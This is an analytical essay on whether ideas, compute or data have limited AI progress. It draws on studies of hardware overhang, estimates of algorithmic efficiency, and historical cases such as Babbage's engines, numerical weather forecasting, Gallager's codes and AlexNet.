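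They examined the middle step, which critics of the forecast usually attack. Faster hardware had helped with chess, computer vision and text processing, but better software often seemed to bring larger gains. Since 1970, hardware had improved a billionfold and the number of people working in computer science had grown twentyfold, but AI had not improved to match. They suggested that progress depends on rare insights and on experiments that must be done in sequence. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't achieve what 1,000 people achieve in ten.

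Their main point is that an overhang lets many copies run at once. If a project can afford H operations a second and one human-level AI needs C, the project can run H / C copies.

If hardware arrives last, H has only just reached C, so the project has one copy and gets a second only when it can afford twice as much hardware. If the design arrives T years after H reached C, and affordable compute grows by a factor of h each year, the project can immediately run

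copies = hᵀ

| Years from sufficient hardware to the design | Copies if compute doubles every two years | Copies if compute grows 5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 25 |
| 5 | 6 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 32 | about 10 million |

The project could also run fewer copies at higher speed, the possibility Salamon stressed, or use the surplus for a larger model. Some people now cite this surplus as a reason not to pause AI development.

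Shulman and Sandberg concluded that the change following human-level AI would be gradual if the AI came early and sudden if it came late. Sandberg adds that a late but gradual transition seems hard to argue for coherently. This goes too far for several reasons.

A project can reuse its training machines to run copies of the AI. If training takes 10²⁶ operations, Cannell's upper figure, and lasts 100 days, the project needs machines that perform about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Cannell puts the brain's equivalent on GPUs at about 10¹⁶ operations a second, so the same machines could afterwards run about 1,200 copies, if memory allowed. A hardware-limited project might therefore begin with a thousand AIs, and an overhang would multiply that number.

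AI could also come late because it needs more hardware than people thought, or because hardware improves more slowly. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that if the brain is highly efficient, human-level AI becomes feasible only near the end of Moore's law, the long trend towards smaller and cheaper transistors. That would leave little room for rapid improvement afterwards. His premises may be wrong, but they are consistent and imply a transition that is both late and gradual.

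Shulman and Sandberg's argument is also in tension with itself, because they explain why software progresses slowly by saying that extra researchers don't help much, and copies of a human-level AI are extra researchers. If insights and experiments have to come one after another, 10,000 copies might do little better than 10,000 people. Faster copies would spend less time thinking, but they would still have to wait for any experiment that did not speed up with them, so an overhang makes a sudden start more likely but does not guarantee it.

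### New programs on old machines

Researchers can measure an overhang in chess by running a modern program with as little computing power as an old machine had. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke estimated that a modern version of Stockfish running on a 486 PC from 1994 would have matched Kasparov, three years before the supercomputer Deep Blue beat him.

Hippke described the method more fully, and revised the result, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). He ran Stockfish 8 on a modern PC and limited how many positions it could examine. He started from its known rating of 3302, on the Elo scale of chess strength, at about 17.5 million positions per move. He played it against a copy of itself with half the thinking time, used the results of 100 to 1,000 games to work out how many points weaker the copy was, and then halved the time again. He did this twelve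 times.

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 8,500 | 2238 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Kasparov's rating in 1997 was about 2860, so Stockfish could give up more than 99% of its search and still play at his level. Hippke used old speed measurements to estimate when an ordinary PC could have examined enough positions, and settled on 1997. Actual PC programs reached Kasparov's level only around 2006, so he puts the overhang at about ten years at most. His matching of speeds to years could be wrong by a factor of a few, and Stockfish might do better on old processors if programmers adapted it to them.

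The history of chess also suggests that a late transition can be gradual. PCs were fast enough for Kasparov-level play about nine years before the programs were good enough, but the programs didn't catch up suddenly. The best PC program had a rating of 1631 in 1984, and its successors improved fairly steadily until they passed the human champions. Programmers found the missing ideas a few at a time, and each idea used some of the surplus computing power. The sudden start that Shulman and Sandberg describe would require AI to remain weak until somebody found one last idea.

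In *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now* (2022), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes a similar test he ran on a neural network. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits from American postal codes, using 7,291 images for training and 2,007 for testing. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, and the network got 5% of the test images wrong. Karpathy's reconstruction trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop and got 4.1% wrong.

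He then added techniques that researchers had developed since 1989, but kept the same images and about the same network size. He changed how the program measured and corrected its errors, shifted the training images slightly to vary them, and switched off some of the network's units at random during training so that it relied less on any one of them. The number of mistakes fell from 82 to 32, an error rate of about 1.6%. Training required 80 passes through the data instead of 23, and would have taken about ten days on the Sun workstation. To go much further, he needed more data and a larger network, and therefore more compute.

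So a 1989 workstation could have run the better method, and a 1997 PC could have played chess as well as Kasparov, but researchers might not have been able to find the ideas on those machines. Stockfish's developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games, often with 30 seconds for the whole game. On Hippke's figures, a PC of about 2020 examines 7.8 million positions a second and a 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995 about 6,200. The Pentium would need more than ten hours to examine as many positions as the modern PC does in one 30-second game, and about 14 months for a thousand such games. Shorter searches would save time but test the program at a weaker level of play. Some newer ideas also depend on newer machines. Hippke found that chess programs based on neural networks lose more strength on slow hardware than the older kind do.

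Karpathy knew in advance which techniques were worth trying. A researcher in 1989 would have had to find them among many that didn't work. Repeating the original training run 100 times would have taken 300 days on the Sun workstation, whereas Karpathy's laptop could do it in two and a half hours.

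## The view that ideas and hardware must advance together

If researchers find good methods mainly by trying many candidates, faster machines speed up the search for ideas, and neither ideas nor hardware can stay far ahead of the other. A design too large for any existing machine would only be a guess, because nobody could test it. If hardware got ahead of the known designs, researchers would use the spare computing power to look for better ones.

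*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is a short early statement of part of this view. Sutton argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use increasing computation beat methods that relied on human knowledge of the task. A researcher's computing power hardly changes during a single project, so adding human knowledge is the obvious way to improve a program. A few years later, much more computing power is available, and a simpler method that can use it overtakes the one built on human knowledge.

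Many chess researchers had tried to program in a human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat Kasparov relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, where programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods that did far more computation beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. So the best method on today's machines may not be the best on tomorrow's, and researchers have trouble predicting which methods will do best later. But Sutton chose his examples from successes, and he doesn't count the general methods that used a lot of computation and failed.

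The kind of hardware matters as well as the amount. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even though other ideas may be as good. She blames unsuitable processors for much of the decades-long delay before researchers accepted neural networks. A more recent example is the capsule network, a 2017 image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the GPUs researchers now use for training. A new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and makers need the use for it to last more than three years. They therefore build chips for methods that are already popular, which makes unusual methods even harder to try. Hooker admits it is hard to know whether a neglected idea would have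 succeeded on different hardware.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

Testing every idea at full size would take too much compute, so researchers try most of them on small models first, but the results can be misleading. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Researchers may also discard an idea that fails on small models but would work on large ones.

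To see how, define the gain from a new method as the number of times more compute the old method needs to match it. Suppose that the gain changes with C, the compute spent on the old method:

gain = g × (C / C₀)ᵏ

Here C₀ is the size of a small test and g is the gain measured in it. If k is 0, the gain is the same at every scale, so the small test is enough to judge the method. If k is 0.2 and g is 0.5, the new method needs twice as much compute as the old one in the small test, but it breaks even at 32 times that size. The gain is 2x at a thousand times the size and about 8x at a million times. These values are invented, but they show how a researcher with a small machine could reasonably reject the better method.

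Ordinary computer algorithms behave in a similar way. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms from the 1940s onwards. The algorithms in each family find exact solutions to the same problem, such as sorting a list. Sherry and Thompson counted an improvement only if it made the number of steps grow more slowly as the problem got larger. Unlike hardware, which improved smoothly, algorithms improved in large, rare jumps. About half the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average.

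The size of the problem made a big difference to how algorithms compared with hardware:

| Items in the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm, a 1990 method for multiplying matrices, is an extreme case. Its number of steps grows more slowly with matrix size than that of earlier methods, but it has so much overhead that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has ever implemented it. They found that such large overhead is unusual.

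This history supports the view that better algorithms are often worth more on bigger machines, but it doesn't show that people need bigger machines to find them. A mathematician can prove on paper how an algorithm's number of steps will grow, and can therefore recognise a better algorithm before any computer has run it. Researchers have no comparable proof for most ways of training neural networks. To learn the value of k, they have to train networks of several sizes and compare the results.

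### How fast algorithmic efficiency is rising

The estimate most people cite comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a gain of 2.8x a year, usually rounded to 3x. Additional compute contributed more to the overall improvement than better methods did.

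Their study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages that make the model more useful, for example by teaching it to reason through a problem before answering.

Tests of AI tend to become too easy within a few years, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 of them into one scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models to assign each model a capability rating and each test a difficulty rating. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. Their main estimate was that algorithmic efficiency increased 6x a year.

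The highest of these estimates comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher looked at models released from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, to estimate how fast the compute needed was falling. The median rate was 16x a year, and an average using weights he chose was nearly 60x.

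| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 6x | 2x to 50x |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x, around a best guess of 20x |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10x | 2x to 50x |

The numbers differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with an existing capability. These developers know the goal is possible, and they can train a small model on the output of a larger one (distillation). An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took only 3% of the compute to train, but somebody had to train the original first. A rate of 60x a year may therefore be a fair guide to how quickly the compute needed for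 an existing capability falls, but it's the wrong number for the wait formula, where s has to describe progress towards something nobody has built.

Recent models also use more inference compute because they generate more reasoning before they answer, so a comparison that counts only training compute overstates their efficiency. Developers may also have trained newer models with particular tests in mind.

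The statistics cause further trouble. The main method in Ho and colleagues (2025) assumes that

capability = a × log(compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the methods. Suppose that better methods add three points of capability a year. If ten times more compute also adds three points, the methods are worth 10x a year. If ten times more compute adds six points, the same improvement in methods is worth only about 3.2x. So everything depends on a, and Scher points out that the authors estimated it from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

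His own method has the same problem with small samples. The rates for individual capability levels ranged from 2x to about 30,000x a year. The trend line with the highest rate starts with Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute, and about a week later a rival model reached the same level with much less. That drop in compute doesn't reflect a year's worth of discoveries made in a week. When a commenter objected that Grok 3 and one Llama model were driving the results, Scher left both out. The weighted average fell from 57x to 44x, but the median stayed at 16x, and the commenter withdrew the objection.

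A single yearly rate also ignores how much more efficiently some developers use compute than others at any given time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports differences of up to 61x in the compute developers need to reach the same capability. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that such problems could make the true rate up to nine times slower than the 2024 estimate.

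Even agreement between estimates may mean little. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three estimates of 3x to 4x a year measure different things, and that one of them measures the cost of running models and owes most of its gain to distillation. The evidence supports little more precision than "severalfold a year."

### How much of the gain depends on scale

If efficiency improved 10x a year, a model would be a million times more efficient than one released six years earlier. Epoch AI doubts this because the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, language models released almost six years apart, don't look different enough to explain a factor of a million.

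Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find out where the gains had come from. They started with the total gain implied by the 2024 estimate, 22,000x between 2012 and 2023. They took a small Transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, replaced its newer parts one at a time with older ones, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most of the parts made a difference of less than 2x. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer itself, gave a gain of 7.9x at this scale. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7x, so combining the gains claimed in separate papers exaggerates progress.

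They then trained Transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and compared them with LSTMs, an older kind of network for processing text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. When they removed the improvements researchers had made to the Transformer since 2017, its performance still rose with compute at almost the same rate, so the growing advantage came from the switch to the Transformer itself.

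They also found that dividing compute better between model size and training text gave an advantage that grew with scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. The two rules give similar results at small scales and increasingly different ones at larger scales.

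Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023. The gains multiply, so the shares below use their logarithms.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

So 88% of the explained gain came from two changes that are worth more at larger scales. With only 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain over about a decade might have been 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's law would have given. On this account, much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas came from two old ideas becoming more valuable as developers bought more hardware.

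This makes the yearly rate depend on the starting point. If developers keep training larger Transformers without discovering anything new, the models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but does not rise relative to an earlier Transformer.

The experiments were small, however. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gains for 2023 by extrapolating their LSTM results to about 100,000 times more compute than they had used, and the trend may not hold that far. LSTMs might also do better at large scale after years of tuning, which Transformers have had. When they made the difference between the two trends 25% larger or smaller, the same two changes still accounted for most of the gain. But their total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000x, and they ran no experiments on training data.

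Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, did test the effect of data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published method of building and training a model and a public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the period, better data gave a gain of 12x and better model designs gave 3.7x. Both together gave about 15x over the six years, or 1.57x a year.

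This is well below the usual estimates, and Patel and Han think that part of the difference is due to scale. They think work on model design was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. As models grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and many of the innovations of those years dealt with such failures. Small experiments can't show the benefit of preventing failures that happen only in large ones. Better data may instead help small models more, because poor text would crowd out something better in a small model, while a large one has room to learn from both.

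If most efficiency gains need growing compute, the wait formula gives too short a wait when hardware stalls. It treats h and s as independent, so when h falls to 1, better algorithms keep closing the gap at the old rate. At the 2.1x a year that Gundlach and colleagues estimate, closing a 1,000x gap would take about 9 years. If only the gains that don't depend on scale continued, at 2.6x every 11 years, it would take about 80 years. The longer figure is an extreme case, because it leaves out better data and assumes that researchers with a fixed amount of hardware would keep looking for the same kinds of ideas.

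### Ideas that were cheap to find

An obvious objection to this view is that some of the most important ideas needed very little compute. Barnett (2025) collected the best evidence for this objection in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the operations for every model trained for the original paper and recorded how powerful the hardware was.

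The Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, including the tests of its separate parts, on one machine with eight GPUs. At full speed that machine would have finished in five or six days. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics that researchers could check without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training across many processors, used the equivalent of about 50 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

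Barnett then asked which of the innovations researchers could have developed under a strict compute limit. About half would have required no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about half could have been developed on eight H100s. He concluded that limits on compute would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they were very tight.

His figures include only the experiments reported in successful papers. They leave out failed attempts and usually the later, larger tests that persuaded developers to adopt an idea. Epoch AI illustrates why those tests matter with two techniques, training a model on people's judgements of its answers and training it to reason at length. Researchers could have thought of both while models were still small, but trying them on a model the size of GPT-2 would probably have been a waste of time. Their value became clear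 only when somebody tried them on much larger models.

The reply fits Chinchilla scaling very well. Kaplan's rule was wrong partly because the experiments behind it were too small, and a researcher who stayed at that size would have had little reason to doubt it. The reply fits the Transformer less well. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was already worth about 77x at 2017 compute levels, so its inventors didn't need a giant machine to see that it was good, though they couldn't have known from their own experiments how much further the advantage would grow.

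Barnett's count also gives every innovation equal weight. If two changes produced most of the gain, the number of ideas that fit under a limit is a poor measure of the progress possible under it. The Transformer, by far the most valuable change in Gundlach's analysis, would have fitted easily under the limit.

Ideas that are cheap to develop may be getting rarer. Among the innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the number of operations rose 2.53x a year. The power of the hardware rose 2.14x a year, while computing got cheaper by only 1.3x a year, so researchers were spending more on each idea. If the trend continues to 2028, a typical innovation of this kind will take 10²⁴ operations and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. That is still 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train the leading models of 2025. Research on new methods seems to need better hardware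 every year, but it needs much less than the largest training runs do.

Researchers might also look for different ideas if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large scale, but suggests this may be because compute was growing. Researchers who expect a machine ten times larger in two years will work on methods that suit it. If they expected to keep the same machine for a decade, they might find methods that made increasingly good use of small training runs, as some university laboratories already do. Barnett makes a similar point about scarcity. The 12x gain from better data in Patel and Han's small experiments suggests that such improvements exist. How far they could go is unknown, because the compute available to leading developers grew throughout the years these studies cover.

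## How long past theories waited for working machines

Older inventions can show what happens when the hardware is missing, which recent AI research can't. In each case below, somebody worked out a theory before anyone had a machine that could carry it out.

| Case | Theory | Working machine | Lag | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical Engine | 1834 | None; ENIAC, a different design, in 1945 | 111 years to ENIAC | Finished drawings, a builder, demand |
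| Difference Engine No. 2 | 1849 | 1991, without its printer | 142 years | Money and a builder |
| Numerical weather forecasting | 1922 | 1950 | 28 years | Better theory, observations, a computer |
| Nuclear fission | 1939 | Reactor in 1942, bomb in 1945 | 3 to 6 years | Pure materials in industrial quantities |
| Turing's chess program | 1948 | 2004 | 56 years | At first a computer, later any reason to bother |
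| Gallager's error-correcting codes | 1960 | Broadcasting standard in 2005 | 45 years | Cheap chips, then attention |
| Convolutional neural networks | 1989 | AlexNet in 2012 | 23 years | Compute, labelled images, better training methods |

If hardware comes last, an old design should work mostly as written once someone builds the machine for it. If ideas come last, suitable machines should have existed for years before anyone found the design. If the two advance together, the design should need substantial changes once people can try it.

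### The engines Babbage never built

The English mathematician Charles Babbage started with the Difference Engine, a machine for printing mathematical tables. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 differ by 3, 5, 7 and 9, and those differences grow by 2 each time, so a machine can produce the whole series by addition alone. In 1834, with that project stalled, he conceived the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose computer that would take instructions from punched cards and keep its memory separate from its processor.

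*The First Computer Program* (Rojas, 2023) reports that Babbage wrote 26 example programs for his Analytical Engine between 1836 and 1841. The design had no instruction for indirect addressing, which lets a program calculate which memory location to use next, but *Unconventional Universal Computation in Babbage's Analytical Engine* (Rojas, 2024) shows that a programmer could have simulated it. In theory, the engine could therefore compute anything a modern computer can. The first multipurpose electronic computer, ENIAC, was ready in 1945, 104 years after the last of Babbage's example programs.

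Swade (1999), in *Babbage Difference Engine #2*, found no evidence from the time that Babbage failed because Victorian workshops couldn't make parts precisely enough. Most histories give that explanation, which would make his failure a clear example of hardware arriving last. Measurements on machines of the period showed that they could repeat a part to within about one and a half thousandths of an inch.

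Doron Swade, curator of computing at the Science Museum in London, led a project to find out whether the precision available to Babbage was good enough to build a working machine. From 1985 the museum built Difference Engine No. 2, which Babbage had designed between 1847 and 1849. Its engineers used modern manufacturing methods but took care never to exceed that precision. They finished the calculating section in 1991 and the printer in 2002, and according to the Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel*, the machine works as Babbage intended.

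So precision was not the obstacle, at least for this engine. Funding and organising the work were difficult even in the 1980s. Swade (2000), in *The building of a time machine*, recalls that a small test piece took four years instead of one. The project had to start again twice during upheavals at the museum, and IBM agreed to pay for everything and then withdrew. The engineers also found layout errors and omissions in Babbage's drawings and had to make new drawings for all 8,000 parts.

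The Analytical Engine would have been a much bigger job. Babbage at one point wanted a memory of 1,000 columns with 50 number wheels each, or 50,000 wheels, not counting the processor. A committee that examined his papers after his death thought the engine would cost at least £10,000 and perhaps three or four times that. It also doubted that the design was complete, because a workshop could not have used most of the drawings.

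The cost may have been within reach, since Babbage had inherited £100,000 in 1827. But the government had already spent £17,500, the price of 22 steam locomotives, on his first Difference Engine and had received about half of its 25,000 parts. His engineer, Joseph Clement, stopped work in 1833 after a dispute over compensation for moving his workshop. The Computer History Museum's *A Brief History* says experts of the day also disagreed about whether anyone needed better tables. A Swedish father and son, Georg and Edvard Scheutz, built working difference engines in the 1840s and 1850s, but both died bankrupt.

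*How Charles Babbage Invented the Computer* (Rojas, 2023) puts more weight on Babbage's constant efforts to improve his designs. He redrew the Analytical Engine from 1834 to 1846 and again from 1857 until he died in 1871, and nobody made a serious effort to build the whole machine. On this account, the Engine is not a case of hardware lagging behind a finished design, because Babbage never finished one.

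The pioneers of electronic computing reinvented many of Babbage's principles, largely without knowing his work, and historians only studied his drawings in detail from the 1970s. The 111 years in the table measure how long before ENIAC Babbage had the idea, not how long a usable design went unbuilt for lack of parts.

### Errors that appeared when somebody ran the theory

In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing and his friend David Champernowne wrote a set of rules for playing chess. The rules gave each piece a value, from 1 for a pawn to 10 for a queen, and added points for factors such as mobility and king safety. They also required the player to follow up every capture until no more were possible. *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* (Friedel and Kasparov, 2017) reports that Turing carried out the rules with pencil and paper in 1952, taking more than half an hour over each move, and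 lost to a colleague in 29 moves.

Alan Turing had begun to program his chess rules on the Ferranti Mark 1, an early computer in Manchester, but he died in 1954 without finishing. The machine could handle very little chess. In November 1951 the German scientist Dietrich Prinz ran a program on it that could only find a checkmate two moves away. In 1956 researchers at Los Alamos got a computer to play on a smaller board without bishops, taking about 20 minutes a move, and programs for the full game followed the next year. The lag for chess programs of roughly this kind was therefore about nine years.

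Turing's chess program was not run on a computer until 2004, when the software company ChessBase wrote a version of it. A modern computer takes less than five milliseconds to choose a move with it. Computers could have run it decades earlier, but better programs existed by then and nobody had much reason to try.

When ChessBase ran Turing's program, ten of its moves differed from those Turing had recorded. It opened by moving the king's pawn one square, while Turing had moved it two. The programmers spent weeks looking for their mistake. Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, wrote his own version and found most of the same differences. Turing's former colleague Donald Michie then told them to look for the mistakes in Turing's work. Turing had evidently dismissed some moves as pointless without calculating their scores. These errors had been in the published record of the program's only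 famous game for half a century.

In 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes argued that forecasters could calculate the weather if they knew the present state of the atmosphere and the laws governing it. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson tried this by hand during the First World War. He divided the atmosphere into cells, replaced the continuous equations with differences between neighbouring cells, and calculated how fast the pressure was changing. In 1922 he published the result and his idea for a forecast factory, which would need 64,000 human computers.

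Richardson forecast that the pressure would change by 145 millibars in six hours, which is more than usually separates a deep storm from fine weather. Lynch (2004), in *Richardson's Forecast*, explains that the arithmetic was correct, though people often tell this as a story about a man who lacked a computer. Small imbalances in the wind and pressure data produced large, fast oscillations called gravity waves. In the real atmosphere these cancel out quickly, but Richardson took the rate of change at one instant and assumed it would continue for six hours. His time step would also have made a longer calculation unstable, for a reason that mathematicians published only in 1928.

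A computer in 1922 would have given Lewis Fry Richardson the same impossible weather forecast sooner. It might also have let him try a shorter time step and discover what was wrong, which was hardly practical when each step took so much labour.

By 1950 meteorologists had balloons that sent back measurements from the upper air, a better theory of large-scale motion, and the ENIAC computer. Lynch (2008), in *The ENIAC Forecasts*, describes how five meteorologists worked on it for 33 days and nights, punching about 100,000 cards, to produce four 24-hour forecasts. Each took about 24 hours to compute. By one measure of error, assuming that the weather would stay the same did as well or better in three of the four cases, though three of the forecasts were clearly better than that assumption by a measure based on how pressure varies from place to place. Routine computer forecasting began in May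 1955.

The team first planned to solve the full equations, as Richardson had tried to, but these needed very short time steps and more computation than the machine could manage. The meteorologist Jule Charney found a simplified system that removed gravity waves and allowed longer steps. Even that took too much computation in three dimensions, so the team used a still simpler equation for a single layer of air. Most meteorologists had thought this equation too crude to be useful. Modern forecasters, with far more compute, have returned to equations much closer to Richardson's.

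The 28-year delay between 1922 and 1950 was due to theory as well as hardware. The 1922 theory had errors that better theory had to fix, and the 1950 theory took the form it did partly because of what ENIAC could do. This is good evidence that ideas and hardware advance together.

### Designs that worked almost as written

Error-correcting codes are closer to a case where theory waited only for hardware. A transmitter adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can detect and correct errors. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that suitable codes could make errors arbitrarily rare at transmission rates below a certain limit, but he didn't show how to build a practical one. In his 1960 doctoral thesis at MIT, Robert Gallager proposed codes in which each extra check covers only a few bits of a long message. The receiver starts with a probability that each bit is a 0 or a 1,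 then uses the checks to revise these probabilities repeatedly until the message satisfies every check.

Decoding Gallager's codes required too much calculation per bit for the electronics of the 1960s, so engineers used codes that were easier to decode. In the mid-1990s David MacKay and Radford Neal found that Gallager's codes came very close to Shannon's limit. By 2005 a satellite television standard included an improved version of the codes, with a decoding method that was recognisably Gallager's.

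Even here, hardware doesn't explain the whole delay. Turbo codes, a different family that is also decoded iteratively, appeared in 1993 and were soon running on chips. Engineers could presumably have built decoders for Gallager's codes then too, if they had remembered the codes.

Gallager had an advantage that most AI researchers lack: he could use mathematics to predict a good deal about how his codes would perform before they were practical to use. A design is more likely to be finished before the hardware it needs is available if its inventor can show on paper that it is good.

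The nuclear bomb is the other case of this kind, and its lag was very short. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence of fission in December 1938, and early in 1939 Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. A reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. By then the United States had spent about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at a time, mostly to produce the fissile material. If we count from 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction, the wait for a reactor was nine years instead of under four.

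The bomb dropped on Hiroshima fired one piece of uranium into another. Its designers were so sure it would work that nobody tested one first. By early May 1945 it was complete except for its uranium, but the last pieces were not ready until late July, so a finished design waited nearly three months for hardware.

The physicists had planned to use the same method for plutonium as for uranium. In 1944 they received the first plutonium samples made in a reactor and discovered that this plutonium underwent spontaneous fission far more often than the small laboratory samples had. A bomb of the planned type would have blown itself apart before most of the plutonium reacted. They had to develop another method, which squeezed the plutonium with explosives, and they thought this design needed a test, unlike the uranium one. Both designs came from the same laboratory and many of the same people. They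 had understood uranium well enough to finish that design on paper, but they couldn't know what was wrong with the first plutonium design until a reactor had made some plutonium.

### Neural networks before AlexNet

AlexNet, a neural network, won a major image-recognition competition by a wide margin in 2012, which led most of the field to adopt neural networks. The lag between theory and working machine could be almost any length, depending on which earlier work is taken as the start. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, starts with the first computational model of a neuron in 1943 and describes the work as sixty years in the making. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima proposed a network with the layout of a convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns anywhere in an image. Backpropagation became widely known in 1986, although mathematicians had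 worked out much of it earlier. In 1989, LeCun's group combined it with a convolutional layout to read postal codes.

Measured from 1989, the lag is 23 years, only slightly more than the ten to twenty that Brooks considers normal for a research idea to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Banks were already using convolutional networks to read cheques in the 1990s, but the machines of the time could not handle ordinary photographs.

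It is possible to estimate when such a machine existed. Training AlexNet took roughly 4 billion operations per image, on 1.2 million images, about 90 times over:

4 × 10⁹ × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ operations

Training AlexNet took five or six days on two gaming graphics cards that cost about $500 each. A 1989 workstation doing a million operations a second would have needed more than 13,000 years for the same training. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997, which could do between one and two trillion operations a second, would have needed only a few days.

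By this estimate, the hardware existed 15 years before AlexNet, but neural network researchers would have been very unlikely to get time on the world's fastest supercomputer for an unpopular idea. They would also have had nothing to train the network on, because the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs didn't appear until 2009. Its makers took the pictures from the web and paid large numbers of people online to label them. AlexNet also relied on newer training techniques, including some that improved Karpathy's reconstruction of the 1989 network.

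Compute, data and technique all improved before the result, and researchers discovered by trying the combination that it worked. This case resembles the weather case more than Gallager's because, although the basic theory was older than the machine, the version that succeeded was new.

### Whether data was what they were waiting for

The physicist and computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross proposed in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016) that a lack of datasets had held AI back more than a lack of algorithms. For six well-known achievements, he compared the age of the main algorithm with that of the main dataset. The hardware in the last column is an addition to his figures.

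| Achievement | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years | Workstations |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | 14 | 6 | IBM supercomputer with 480 special chess chips |
| Google's translation system, 2005 | 17 | 0 | Large clusters of servers |
| Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 | 90 servers with 2,880 processor cores |
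| GoogLeNet classifies images, 2014 | 25 | 4 | Google's distributed computing system |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 | GPUs |
| Mean | 18.2 | 2.7 | |

He correctly calculated that the algorithms were about 18 years old on average and the datasets under three. He concluded that useful algorithms may often go unnoticed in the literature until someone provides good data, and that better datasets might speed up breakthroughs tenfold.

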